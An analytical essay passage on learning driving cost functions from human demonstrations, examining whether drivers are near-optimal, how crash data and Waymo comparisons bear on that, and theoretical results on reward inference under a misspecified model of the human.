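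The test supports comparing trajectories within each scene rather than pooling them across scenes, at least for smoothness. It doesn't show that ranking beats hand-tuned weights or a maximum-entropy fit, because it compared ranking only with the classifier. Fan and colleagues report good performance over more than 25,000 miles on the road between April and July 2018, but give no figures for comparison.

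### A hundred scenes in which the human never wins

Take 100 scenes with 100 random trajectories each, and suppose the human beats 95 and loses to five in every scene. Exact optimality is then false in all 100 scenes. Suppose also that, under the true cost function, the 95 worse trajectories cost one unit more than the human's on average, and the five better ones cost 0.1 less. The true cost function's loss per scene is

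5 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 95 × 1 = −4.25

This loss is far below the zero loss of an all-zero cost function, so training can work even though the human never made the best choice. But the loss also depends on how much better the other trajectories are. If the five better trajectories were each a full unit better, the loss would be 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. Training would then favor an all-zero cost function over the true one, even though the human's rank hadn't changed.

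Even when the true cost function has a negative loss, another function may have a lower one. Suppose the five better trajectories all leave more room behind the car ahead. A cost function that also penalizes long gaps can rank the human's drive first in every scene. If it gives those five a cost 0.1 higher than the human's drive and leaves the costs of the other 95 unchanged, the loss falls to −4.775. Training therefore favors the cost function that makes tailgating optimal.

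The result is different if the five are better for unrelated reasons, such as braking earlier in one scene and setting off sooner in the next. A simple cost function can't reverse all of those comparisons without getting others wrong, so the learned cost will probably stay closer to the true one. A neural network with enough features can more easily fit the mistaken comparisons along with the correct ones.

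The model learns from the ranking in this example that swerving, lurching and driving at obstacles are bad, because the 95 worse trajectories do those things and the human doesn't. It can't learn from the ranking that the human should have left more room. Fan and colleagues criticise matching average features because it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour even when that behaviour isn't optimal. Their own method has the same weakness when the flaw is a consistent habit. They assume that the human may come second or fifth, but the loss always falls when the human moves up, so training always pushes the human towards first place. The patent states that the trained model should rank the demonstration highest in each scenario.

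The patent also allows the demonstration to be an average of several human drives. Averaging would reduce the effect of one driver's mistakes but not of a habit that all the drivers share. It could also create new errors. For example, if half the drivers pass a parked car on the left and half on the right, the averaged path could run into the car.

### How bad the random samples are

The human's rank of 95% depends as much on the sampled trajectories as on the driver. Adding 900 absurd trajectories to each scene would raise it to 99.5%, because the same drive would beat 995 out of 1,000. Keeping only the ten best of the original 100 alternatives would lower it to 50%, because the drive would beat five out of ten. If the five it beats have costs only 0.1 higher than the human's drive, the true cost function's loss becomes 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475, and an all-zero function has a lower loss.

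Bad samples make it easy to satisfy the assumption that human driving ranks near the top on average, but each comparison provides very little information. Good samples provide more information about fine trade-offs, but they include more trajectories that really are better than the human's, and training treats each of these as an error in the cost function.

More recently, Yao and colleagues found that easy samples, meaning obviously bad candidates, dominate the training of planners that choose from thousands of trajectories. These planners learn mainly to avoid clear mistakes and have trouble telling a good trajectory from one that is nearly as good.

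Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, directly tested the choice of training samples. They left two existing planners unchanged and trained a separate network to score the planners' candidate trajectories. The training labels came from a simulator rather than a human ranking, so the experiment did not test how well people drive. Adding about 437,000 random trajectories to the training set raised the first planner's driving score only from 89.71 to 89.72, while adding the same number of designed trajectories raised it to 90.05. The second planner's score rose from 90.12 to 90.22 with random trajectories and to 90.41 with designed ones.

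Li and colleagues made the designed trajectories by shifting the human's own trajectory sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the car ahead, until it either just avoided breaking a rule or just broke it. The gains are small, but they came from the placement of the samples rather than their number.

Unsafe trajectories close to the human's are common enough to use in training. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes a search through 16,000 stored trajectories for ones that resemble the human's but fail a safety test. The search found at least one for 85.8% of the training examples, and the median distance from the human's trajectory was 0.80 metres. A planner can learn how much room to leave at a kerb by comparing the human's trajectory with one this close, but not by comparing it with a wild swerve.

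Even with harder samples, Baidu's loss never directly compares two random trajectories, because every comparison involves the human's drive. On the road there is no human drive to choose, so the planner has to pick from the other trajectories. Their order depends on how well the network generalises.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* trains a planner to give the human's drive a lower cost than 512 sampled trajectories per scene. It averages the loss over the 32 worst violations, so the easiest samples have no effect. In one version, how much higher a sample's cost had to be depended only on its distance from the human's drive. On held-out recordings from German roads, that version gave the unsafe trajectory a higher cost than the safe one in only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With larger margins for samples that collide or leave the road, the share rose to 63%, and the planner's collision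 rate fell from 1.71% to 0.68%. The extra information about safety came from collision and road-boundary checks, not from the human's rank.

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, go further and compare the alternatives with each other. They bend and stretch each recorded drive into thousands of variants, then simulate and score them. They keep a scene only if at least 256 distinct variants score 95 or more out of 100 on NAVSIM's scale, which excluded 25 scenes and left 103,263. In each remaining scene, the recorded drive was therefore one of hundreds of good options. An optional part of their training compares pairs of candidates, with at least one from the top eight, and gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score. The simulator determines which candidate ranks higher, so the human's rank no longer matters, but the planner will learn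 any flaw in the simulator's scoring.

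## The argument that drivers are near-optimal, premise by premise

Baidu assumed that its expert drivers would rank near the top, and Huang and colleagues assumed that the labelled car in their dataset drove well. Spelled out, the argument behind both assumptions has four premises:

1. Drivers pursue the objective that the planner should have.
2. They pursue it competently.
3. Their errors are random and average out.
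4. The features and the candidate set can express what drivers care about.

If all four premises hold, the cost function that best explains the recordings will be close to the one the planner should use. But the premises can fail independently. For example, a highly skilled driver may set a bad example by speeding to escape the police, and a beginner with good goals may still stall the car.

### Passengers who want a gentler driver

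Much of the work on learning driving styles assumes that people want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this on 15 university students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route that included merging, overtaking slow cars and turning at junctions. In a later session they rode as passengers through four of these situations, each in four styles: their own, another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style created by the researchers. Nobody told them that one of the drives was theirs. The researchers also changed the scenery and the task order and smoothed out some of the steering wobble, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by its quirks.

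Basu and colleagues scored each drive for defensiveness, using measures such as following distance and speed at junctions. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one situation. Yet, depending on the situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, while 46% to 67% failed to identify which drive was actually closest.

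The test used about 60 data points from only 15 people, so the p-value makes the study look stronger than it is. The simulator didn't move, so nobody could feel the braking or cornering. The difference was significant in only two of the four situations: a lane change with another car approaching fast, and a left turn at traffic lights. In another lane-changing task, several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, and on average the students preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One student, shown their own drive, said it left more room than they would have.

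Still, the overall direction is plausible. Someone with a foot over the brake can tolerate a gap that would alarm the same person in the passenger seat, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. A cost function fitted to a driver's gaps reflects how much closeness a person tolerates while in control, but the planner applies it to someone who isn't. Recording more of the same driving won't correct this. Asking people to demonstrate the style they would like may not work either, if about half of them can't recognize their own.

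The choice of objective also affects other people on the road. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the chief technology officer and chief executive of the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, give the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. Driving slowly is safer if a child runs out, but driving too slowly makes the car less useful and holds up everyone behind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want this trade-off to be transparent so that society can influence it through regulation. A cost function learned from recordings would instead base the trade-off on how fast people already drive there, even though the driver saves time and the child bears most of the risk.

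Passengers' wishes may also conflict with safety. Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, told Automotive Fleet that designers must put safety ahead of rider preferences. The article's example is driving more slowly than a human would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. If Mueller is right, even a perfect record of passengers' preferences would give the planner the wrong objective in such places.

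### Common but incorrect

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz of Mobileye object more bluntly to learning from what drivers do. In their slide deck *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they argue that the objective of predicting the trajectory a human would take "prefers 'common & incorrect' over 'rare & correct'". Their main example is the stop sign, where they say most drivers slow down without stopping completely. They also list drivers who cut in line and reckless drivers. In its summary of a 2024 talk on the same theme, Mobileye calls this the alignment problem of self-driving cars.

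Their objection was to end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands, but it also applies to learned cost functions. At the junction where seven drivers in ten roll through the stop sign, the fitted cost of rolling was 0.85 units lower than that of stopping. If recordings from other situations imply that the seconds saved by rolling are worth 2 units, the fit sets the penalty for ignoring the sign at 1.15. By this estimate, drivers care about stop signs, but usually not enough to stop. The planner needs a penalty above 2, or a hard rule, and recordings of more skilful drivers with the same priorities would not provide either.

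Reckless drivers are an odd item on Mobileye's list, since most drivers presumably aren't reckless. They wouldn't affect a system that copied only the most frequent choice, but a maximum-entropy fit matches average features, and every reckless drive shifts the average.

Mobileye has a commercial interest here because it sells a competing design in which formal safety rules separate correct from incorrect behaviour. Its slides include no count of rolling stops. Much common driving is also correct, since people mostly stay in their lane, stop at red lights and slow down for bends. The objection matters where the majority is wrong, and rules can fix those cases only if somebody knows which they are. That is easy for a stop sign but much harder for the gap to leave in dense traffic, where engineers turned to demonstrations because they couldn't write down the answer.

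### How often drivers crash

Crash records are the most complete evidence on drivers' competence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compiles official American figures, which show about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles. They also show 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, a rate that has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

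Crash rates are higher on city streets than the national average. In cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, according to IIHS figures cited in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would be in a police-reported crash about every 20 years. The true interval between crashes is shorter, because around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

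These averages mix very different kinds of driving. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Across the 50 largest urban areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways. In the four areas where Waymo had enough mileage to compare crash rates by hour, the rate between midnight and 4 a.m. was about two to six times the overall average. Waymo points to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving.

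Leaving these night drives out of the training data would remove a small share of human error, because only 1.5% of human mileage falls in those hours. Even at six times the average crash rate, they would account for about 9% of crashes. The rest happen when people are driving to work or to the shops.

Carrier Management (2020) repeats traffic experts' estimate that human error causes roughly nine in ten crashes. That estimate covers only trips that ended in a crash. Most driving mistakes don't cause a crash, so the estimate doesn't measure how often drivers make them.

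### What a crash rate leaves out

A learned cost function depends on millions of manoeuvres that don't end in a crash. At an average of 25 mph, a million miles contains about 29 million five-second trajectories. With 4.06 reported crashes per million miles, about one trajectory in seven million ends in a reported crash.

A driving habit can therefore be dangerous yet almost never lead to a crash. Suppose a driver always follows one second behind the car ahead, and this triples the risk. The chance of a reported crash in any given five seconds is still below one in two million, so the driver may go for years without one. Meanwhile, every recording of that driver in traffic lowers the learned penalty for following closely. The same is true of habitual speeding. A clean record shows only that a driver has avoided crashes, which is a much lower standard than balancing speed, comfort and distance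 well.

The recordings are too short to contain many crashes. The Waymo dataset that Huang and colleagues used holds about 580 hours of scenes, and a driver at the average speed and crash rate above would have about 0.06 reported crashes in that time. Yet Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* reports apparent collisions in 4.2% of the trajectories in a sample of 5,000 scenes from this dataset, and apparent departures from the road in 16.3%. Cornelisse attributes these to labelling errors, since the dataset represents normal driving, so collision counts from such data would reflect labelling errors more than driving.

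Judging ordinary manoeuvres requires naturalistic driving studies, which record volunteers' everyday driving. Basu and colleagues took some of their measures from one by Lee and colleagues, which covered 8,667 lane changes by 16 commuters over 23,949 miles. Lee and colleagues classified each lane change by how badly it cut off the car in the next lane and how soon the driver needed to move over. At the city crash rate, that mileage would produce an average of only 0.1 reported crashes, so crash records would provide almost nothing to grade.

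Such grades come closer to what a planner needs, but they still don't measure optimality. A driver who cuts in sharply to avoid debris makes a severe lane change, but it may be the best one available. These studies are also harder to use as a general benchmark because, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*, data from such sources are limited and cover only particular times and places.

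### Driverless cars on the same streets

Cars without human drivers provide stronger evidence that people could drive better. *Do time of day and day of week matter...* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. It combines crash records with hourly traffic volumes to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places at the same times. Compared with that estimate, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 90% fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

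Matching the human benchmark to where and when Waymo drives matters because robotaxis do much of their driving late at night. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. Waymo's safety page, which adjusts for location, gives similar results for 271 million miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

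Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, who did not rely on Waymo's analysis, found a smaller but still large reduction in crashes. Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, such as a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers read each incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

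If drivers were near-optimal for safety alone, crash reductions of this size on the same streets would be impossible. But a planner's cost function also includes time and comfort, which neither study compares, and a car could in principle avoid most crashes by driving very slowly. The results make it likely, but don't quite prove, that people could drive much more safely while giving up little time or comfort.

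The crash figures also don't distinguish bad trajectories from inattention. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Some of that difference may come from longer gaps, and some from constant monitoring of the road. Only the gaps would affect a learned cost function. Someone who reads a message while driving two seconds behind a van still leaves a good trajectory in the recording unless the van brakes hard. That happens rarely, so inattention can cause many crashes while spoiling very few demonstrations.

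Driving that is optimal for a human may also be suboptimal for an automated planner. A driver who needs a second and a half to react is right to keep a long gap, but a planner that reacts faster could follow more closely at the same risk. Learning from recordings of that driver would make the planner too cautious.

### Trained drivers and the public

Both crash comparisons use the general public as their human benchmark. That includes the impaired, drowsy and inattentive drivers IIHS president David Harkey mentions. A developer's staff drivers work assigned shifts in cars that record what they do, which should remove most drunk driving and at least some of the fatigue and distraction. Public crash rates therefore probably overstate how often these drivers make serious mistakes.

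The size of the difference is unclear because neither comparison has a separate benchmark for trained drivers. The IIHS sample contains 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes in which a person was supervising the automation, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so the published data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for supervised driving. Even that rate would describe people supervising a computer rather than driving.

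Training may also change what drivers are trying to do. If a company tells its drivers to stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead, their recordings will reflect the company's trade-off between time and distance. That trade-off could be better than the drivers' own, but the "human preference" in the data then comes partly from the company's instructions, and an engineer could have put the two-second rule directly into the planner. The more a developer relies on instructions to make drivers near-optimal, the less it learns from their demonstrations.

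### Errors that cancel

Competent drivers still make mistakes, and the argument needs those mistakes to leave the learned cost function roughly unchanged. Errors that follow the Boltzmann-rational model do so automatically, because they change only the scale of the weights. For any other errors, write τᵢ° for the trajectory that the i-th driver would have driven without them:

f(τᵢ*) = f(τᵢ°) + eᵢ

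For the maximum-entropy fit with a linear cost, the average of the errors eᵢ must approach zero in every feature as the number of recordings grows. Errors from a habit that most drivers share don't average to zero, however many recordings there are.

The errors have to cancel in the features, which is a stricter condition than cancelling in the gap itself. Suppose a driver aims for a gap of 1.5 seconds and drifts equally often to 1 second and 2 seconds. The errors in time average to zero. But the gap feature exp(−h²) is 0.37 at 1 second and 0.02 at 2 seconds, so its average is 0.19, compared with 0.11 at a steady 1.5 seconds. The recordings then have the same average feature value as those of someone who steadily follows at about 1.3 seconds.

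### Eye contact at a crossing

Even a driver with the right objective and no errors can produce misleading demonstrations if the planner can't represent the reasons for the driver's choices. For example, a driver may make different but sensible decisions when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb by a crossing. On three approaches out of four, the pedestrian meets the driver's eye and waves the car on, so the driver continues. On the fourth, the pedestrian is looking at a phone, so the driver brakes.

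None of Huang and colleagues' seven features records where a pedestrian is looking. If the four approaches are otherwise identical, a fit with only those features treats them as the same situation, in which drivers continue three times out of four. The fit therefore gives continuing a cost ln 3 ≈ 1.1 units lower than braking. A planner that minimises this cost will continue every time, including past the person with the phone. Better drivers or more recordings won't help, because the fit merges two situations that the drivers could tell apart. Adding a feature for the pedestrian's gaze direction would help if the car's sensors could measure it reliably.

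A driver's weights may also depend on the situation. In Basu and colleagues' study, the difference between the students' own style and the one they preferred varied significantly from task to task. A single set of weights can't capture that unless other features describe the situation. Rosbach and colleagues at Volkswagen dealt with this by learning separate weights for straight and curvy roads. That helps with differences an engineer has thought of, but each split leaves less data for each set of weights.

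A limited candidate set can also distort a demonstration. In Huang and colleagues' planner, every candidate ends in the middle of a lane after five seconds. A driver might move a metre to the left to give a lorry on the right more room, and still be there when the five seconds end. The candidate with the closest end point is probably one that stays in the middle of the lane. Projection then replaces the driver's path with one that is a metre closer to the lorry, and the fit underestimates how much the driver cared about distance from the lorry.

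In Volkswagen's planner, the candidate trajectories also depend on the cost function that training is supposed to find. The planner builds trajectories step by step and drops unpromising ones, based partly on its current cost weights. When Rosbach and colleagues started from an expert's weights instead of random ones, the closest candidates matched the human drives 7% better on average. They suggest regenerating the candidates as the weights improve. Until that is done, a human choice may look odd only because the planner has already discarded similar trajectories.

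### Better than tuning by hand

A defender of learned costs can concede much of this and reply that the four premises set too high a standard, because fitting the weights to human drives only has to make the car drive better than setting them by hand does. The engineer who sets them doesn't know the true cost function either. That engineer probably drives too, and may tune the car until it feels right, so hand-tuned weights can contain the same habits as the recordings.

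Rosbach and colleagues made the comparison this reply depends on, testing learned cost-function weights against a motion-planning expert's. The cost function had 12 features, including speed relative to a target, acceleration, jerk, distance from kerbs and the lane centre, and a penalty for creeping forward where the car should stop. They ran the test on separate stretches of road, over 944 planning cycles on straight road and 369 on curvy road.

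Training from the expert's weights reduced the average distance to the human drive by the 22% and 4% already mentioned, and made the distance vary less between planning cycles. Training from random weights reduced the average distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curvy ones, though random weights are easy to improve on. So the method can find useful weights without an expert's starting point, which is a practical advantage even where the final result is only slightly better.

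The comparison left out the situations in which human judgement is most doubtful. Rosbach and colleagues recorded their data in static environments and switched off object recognition and the prediction of other road users' intentions, so the planner never had to decide how far to stay from a moving car or whether to yield. The results cover only how a car keeps its lane and manages its speed with nobody in the way.

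The measure of success is a bigger problem for the reply. If the expert had deliberately tuned the car to keep further from the kerb than people do, the test would have counted that as an error. Closeness to a human drive shows that learning beat tuning only if the human drive was better, which the reply was supposed to avoid assuming. A fairer comparison would use a standard that neither side had trained on, such as the kind of blind passenger ratings that Basu and colleagues collected, together with counts of broken rules and near-collisions.

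The reply is more convincing when the learned cost doesn't have to guarantee safety. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the reward function in Volkswagen's planner can shape the driving style without compromising safety, because the planner also has hard limits. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that society will not tolerate "lapses of judgement" from a machine, even though human drivers have them. A learned cost that beats an engineer's weights only on average would not meet that standard at a stop sign or a crossing. It could be enough for deciding how briskly to pull away from a junction, where a poor choice annoys the passengers and an engineer has little basis for setting the weights.

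## Random and systematic error in the driver

Drivers brake a little early one day and a little late the next, and they also have habits that bias every drive in the same direction. The day-to-day variation mostly flattens the cost function learned from their driving, while the habits move its minimum and so change which trajectory a planner favors.

Suppose a driver prefers to stop 20 m behind a stationary queue. The cost of stopping at a gap g is w(g − g₀)², where g₀ is the preferred gap and w measures how much the driver minds missing it. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver's gaps form a bell curve around g₀. The best-fitting g₀ is the average recorded gap, and the best-fitting w, as with distance from the lane centre, is one divided by twice the variance. If the gaps average 20 m, a standard deviation of 3 m gives w = 0.056 per square metre and a standard deviation of 6 m gives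 0.014, but the lowest cost is at 20 m in both cases. If the driver consistently stops 15 m too close, with a standard deviation of 3 m, w is still 0.056 but the lowest cost is at 5 m.

Choices between separate options work in a similar way. In the van example, hanging back nine times out of ten gave a cost difference of 2.2. If the same driver picks at random on one occasion in five, the share of times they hang back falls to 82% and the cost difference to 1.5. More random picks would shrink the difference further but can't reverse it.

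Random error can still do some harm, because a planner trades the gap off against other things. When a driver controls one feature clumsily, the learned weight on that feature is lower, so the planner sacrifices that feature more readily. Suppose that in a new scene the car's tail would block a side road, and each extra metre of gap adds 0.2 to the cost. The planner stops 18.2 m behind the queue with the steady driver's weight and 12.8 m behind it with the clumsy driver's weight, although both drivers wanted the same gap.

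### One second late

A driver who habitually notices hazards late introduces systematic error into the learned cost. For example, a driver travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) wants to stop 20 m behind a queue. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes 37.5 m, so the driver should start braking 57.5 m from the queue. But this driver always notices hazards one second late, so the car covers another 15 m first, and the same braking stops it 5 m behind the queue.

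A learner that assumes the driver saw the queue in time can only conclude that the driver wanted 5 m, because a driver who wanted 20 m would have braked earlier. Nothing in the recording looks like a mistake, since the braking is smooth and the car stops safely.

When the driver's error is systematic, more data only reduces the uncertainty around the wrong estimate. With a standard deviation of 3 m, the average of 100 stops has a standard error of 0.3 m, and the driver's real preference is 50 standard errors from that average. With 10,000 stops, it is 500 standard errors away. Delays that vary from stop to stop don't average to zero either, because nobody notices a queue before it is visible.

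More data does not protect against systematic error. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published use of IRL they know of, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But if travellers shared a false belief about how long a particular junction takes, that many trips would only have reinforced the error in the model.

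The same delay can also distort a different weight. A driver who notices late but still keeps the 20 m gap has only 22.5 m left to stop, and must brake at 5 m/s². The recorded gap is then correct, but the learned weight on hard braking is too low. An engineer who corrected the gap weight for late perception would therefore improve the cost function for some drivers but make it less accurate for drivers like this one.

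### Preferences and mistakes that look the same

The recorded stops fit a driver who wants a 20 m gap but notices late just as well as one who wants a 5 m gap and notices in time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity arises for any behaviour. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward function and a decision procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included.

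They showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a procedure can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The theorem assumes the learner already has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and surroundings, so more recordings can't help. Whatever the learner does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible.

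Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for ambiguity, doesn't help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless, and that the person wants to do exactly what they did and does it perfectly. Every sensible explanation also has a version of about the same complexity that reverses both the person's goal and their skill at pursuing it. For example, a driver who wants to avoid collisions and is good at it produces the same recordings as one who wants to crash and is very bad at it.

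These results hold for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones, but they label this a conjecture.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation can supply. Engineers routinely make such assumptions. For example, requiring collisions to have a positive cost rules out the driver who wants to crash. It doesn't separate the two drivers at the queue, because both dislike collisions and wanting to stop 5 m behind a stationary car isn't odd. The theorem is a weak objection to learned costs in general, but the assumptions that engineers find easy to make don't remove the ambiguity it describes.

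### How wrong the driver model can be

Practical methods fix the decision procedure in advance, usually as the Boltzmann-rational model, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what "close enough" would have to mean. Let f be the learner's model of how a reward R produces behaviour, and g the way the driver really behaves. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R′ for which

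f(R′) = g(R)

The model f tolerates the mismatch if R′ is always equivalent to the true R.

If R′ only has to identify the best action, the Boltzmann-rational model works with any noise that leaves that action the most frequent. The late driver doesn't meet that condition, because the best action at 57.5 m from the queue is to brake and this driver almost never brakes there.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about dynamics (what each action leads to) or about how heavily the driver discounts the future. Noticing late has the same effect as brakes that respond a second later than the driver expects, so it amounts to an error about dynamics. Discounting matters too, because scoring only the next five seconds implies an assumption about how far ahead the driver was looking.

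Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If either the assumed discount factor or the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, the learner has no guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Nearly correct assumptions therefore don't guarantee nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate had expected that they would give such results in their 2022 work, which required exactly the right optimal behaviour.

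The reason is a kind of bonus that cancels itself out. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole drive these additions cancel, except for a starting term that the driver can't change. The bonus therefore has no effect on behaviour, and a learner can't tell whether it is there. But if the learner's γ is slightly off, each step leaves a remainder equal to the error in γ times Φ(s′). With 0.98 in place of 0.99 and values of Φ in the thousands, the remainders are in the tens, which can swamp everything the driver cares about.

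This is a worst case over every possible reward function. A cost function with seven weights on gaps, speeds and jerks can hardly represent a hidden bonus of that kind. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is in the restricted set. That condition is hard to meet when a driver responds to things the features leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance.

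A further theorem shows that, if the set of possible rewards is broad enough, even a tiny change in behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. Two rewards can both leave a driver almost indifferent yet rank all the options in opposite orders. If drivers close up on the van 51% of the time, the fitted reward for closing up is 0.04 higher than for hanging back; at 49%, it is 0.04 lower. This is less serious for driving than it sounds, because a driver that close to indifference loses very little when the planner picks the other option.

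### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of choice probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ*.

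The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the demonstrator, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance ε above zero. In every such case, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within ε of the model in every situation and for every reward, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

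Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator after looking at the data, changing the probabilities only at the exact actions recorded. For example, a narrow spike at a steering angle of 2.31 degrees carries almost no probability, so the demonstrator stays close to the model, but the spikes entirely determine the fit. No real driver strongly prefers 2.31 degrees to both 2.30 and 2.32, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

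The encouraging theorem needs two assumptions. First, a single set of parameters must fit the data best under the true model of the driver. Second, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards as the parameters change, at a rate of at least c > 0, for both the real driver and the model. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(driver ‖ model)]

The left side is an average over possible datasets, and the right side is an average over the situations the driver actually gets into. Both averages use probabilities calculated at the true reward.

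The late driver shows how large an error the theorem allows. Suppose each stop is a single choice of gap with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the preferred gap is the only unknown. Then c = 1/9, the divergence is 15²/(2 × 9) = 12.5, and the bound on the squared error is 2 × 9 × 12.5 = 225 square metres, so the error can be at most 15 m. The learner's error is exactly 15 m, even though both assumptions hold. The theorem guarantees that halving the delay would halve the largest possible error, but a large bias can still cause a large error.

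The second assumption has two parts, one about the model and one about the real driver. An engineer can check the first part for a maximum-entropy fit with a linear cost, where c depends on how much the features vary among the likely candidates. If two features almost always rise and fall together, such as average speed and distance covered, c is close to zero and the bound is useless. The second part requires, roughly, that an option that becomes less appealing as a parameter rises doesn't become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this requirement fails.

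They also calculate the divergence for particular biases. For a person with a false picture of the dynamics, it is at most

2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)²

times the largest error in the person's transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 100,000. The damage is bounded, but by a number too large to reassure anyone.

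This appears to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found no protection against wrong dynamics. The results differ mostly because Hong and colleagues' first assumption, that there is a unique best fit, excludes the hidden bonuses that cause the trouble. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best fit, and that the squared distance between two rewards can be tiny even when they rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' assumptions seem more realistic for a planner with a few well-separated features and a fixed scale, but Skalse and Abate's warning matters more for a large neural cost function.

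The experiments support the encouraging theorem in easy cases. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated randomness, overvalued the near future or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the assumed model of the person. They also had ten people play a moon-landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to this human policy, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. Each of these tasks had only one unknown number in the reward, which is far easier to infer than seven weights.

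### Biases that reveal more

A learner that knows a driver's bias can learn more from that driver than from a perfect one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random decision problems, every type of bias except one had some setting at which a learner with the correct model of the bias inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The one exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

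One test simulated a motorway merge with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same when speed mattered little, but otherwise tried to overtake by going off the road.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of learned and true weights (maximum 1) |
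|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Observing the most short-sighted driver provides almost exactly ln 2 of information, the value of one yes-or-no answer about whether this driver cares enough about speed to leave the road. Observing the far-sighted driver's merge provides almost none, because every sensible driver merges there. This limits any method that learns from good driving, since it learns least about drivers' priorities in situations where all good drivers act alike.

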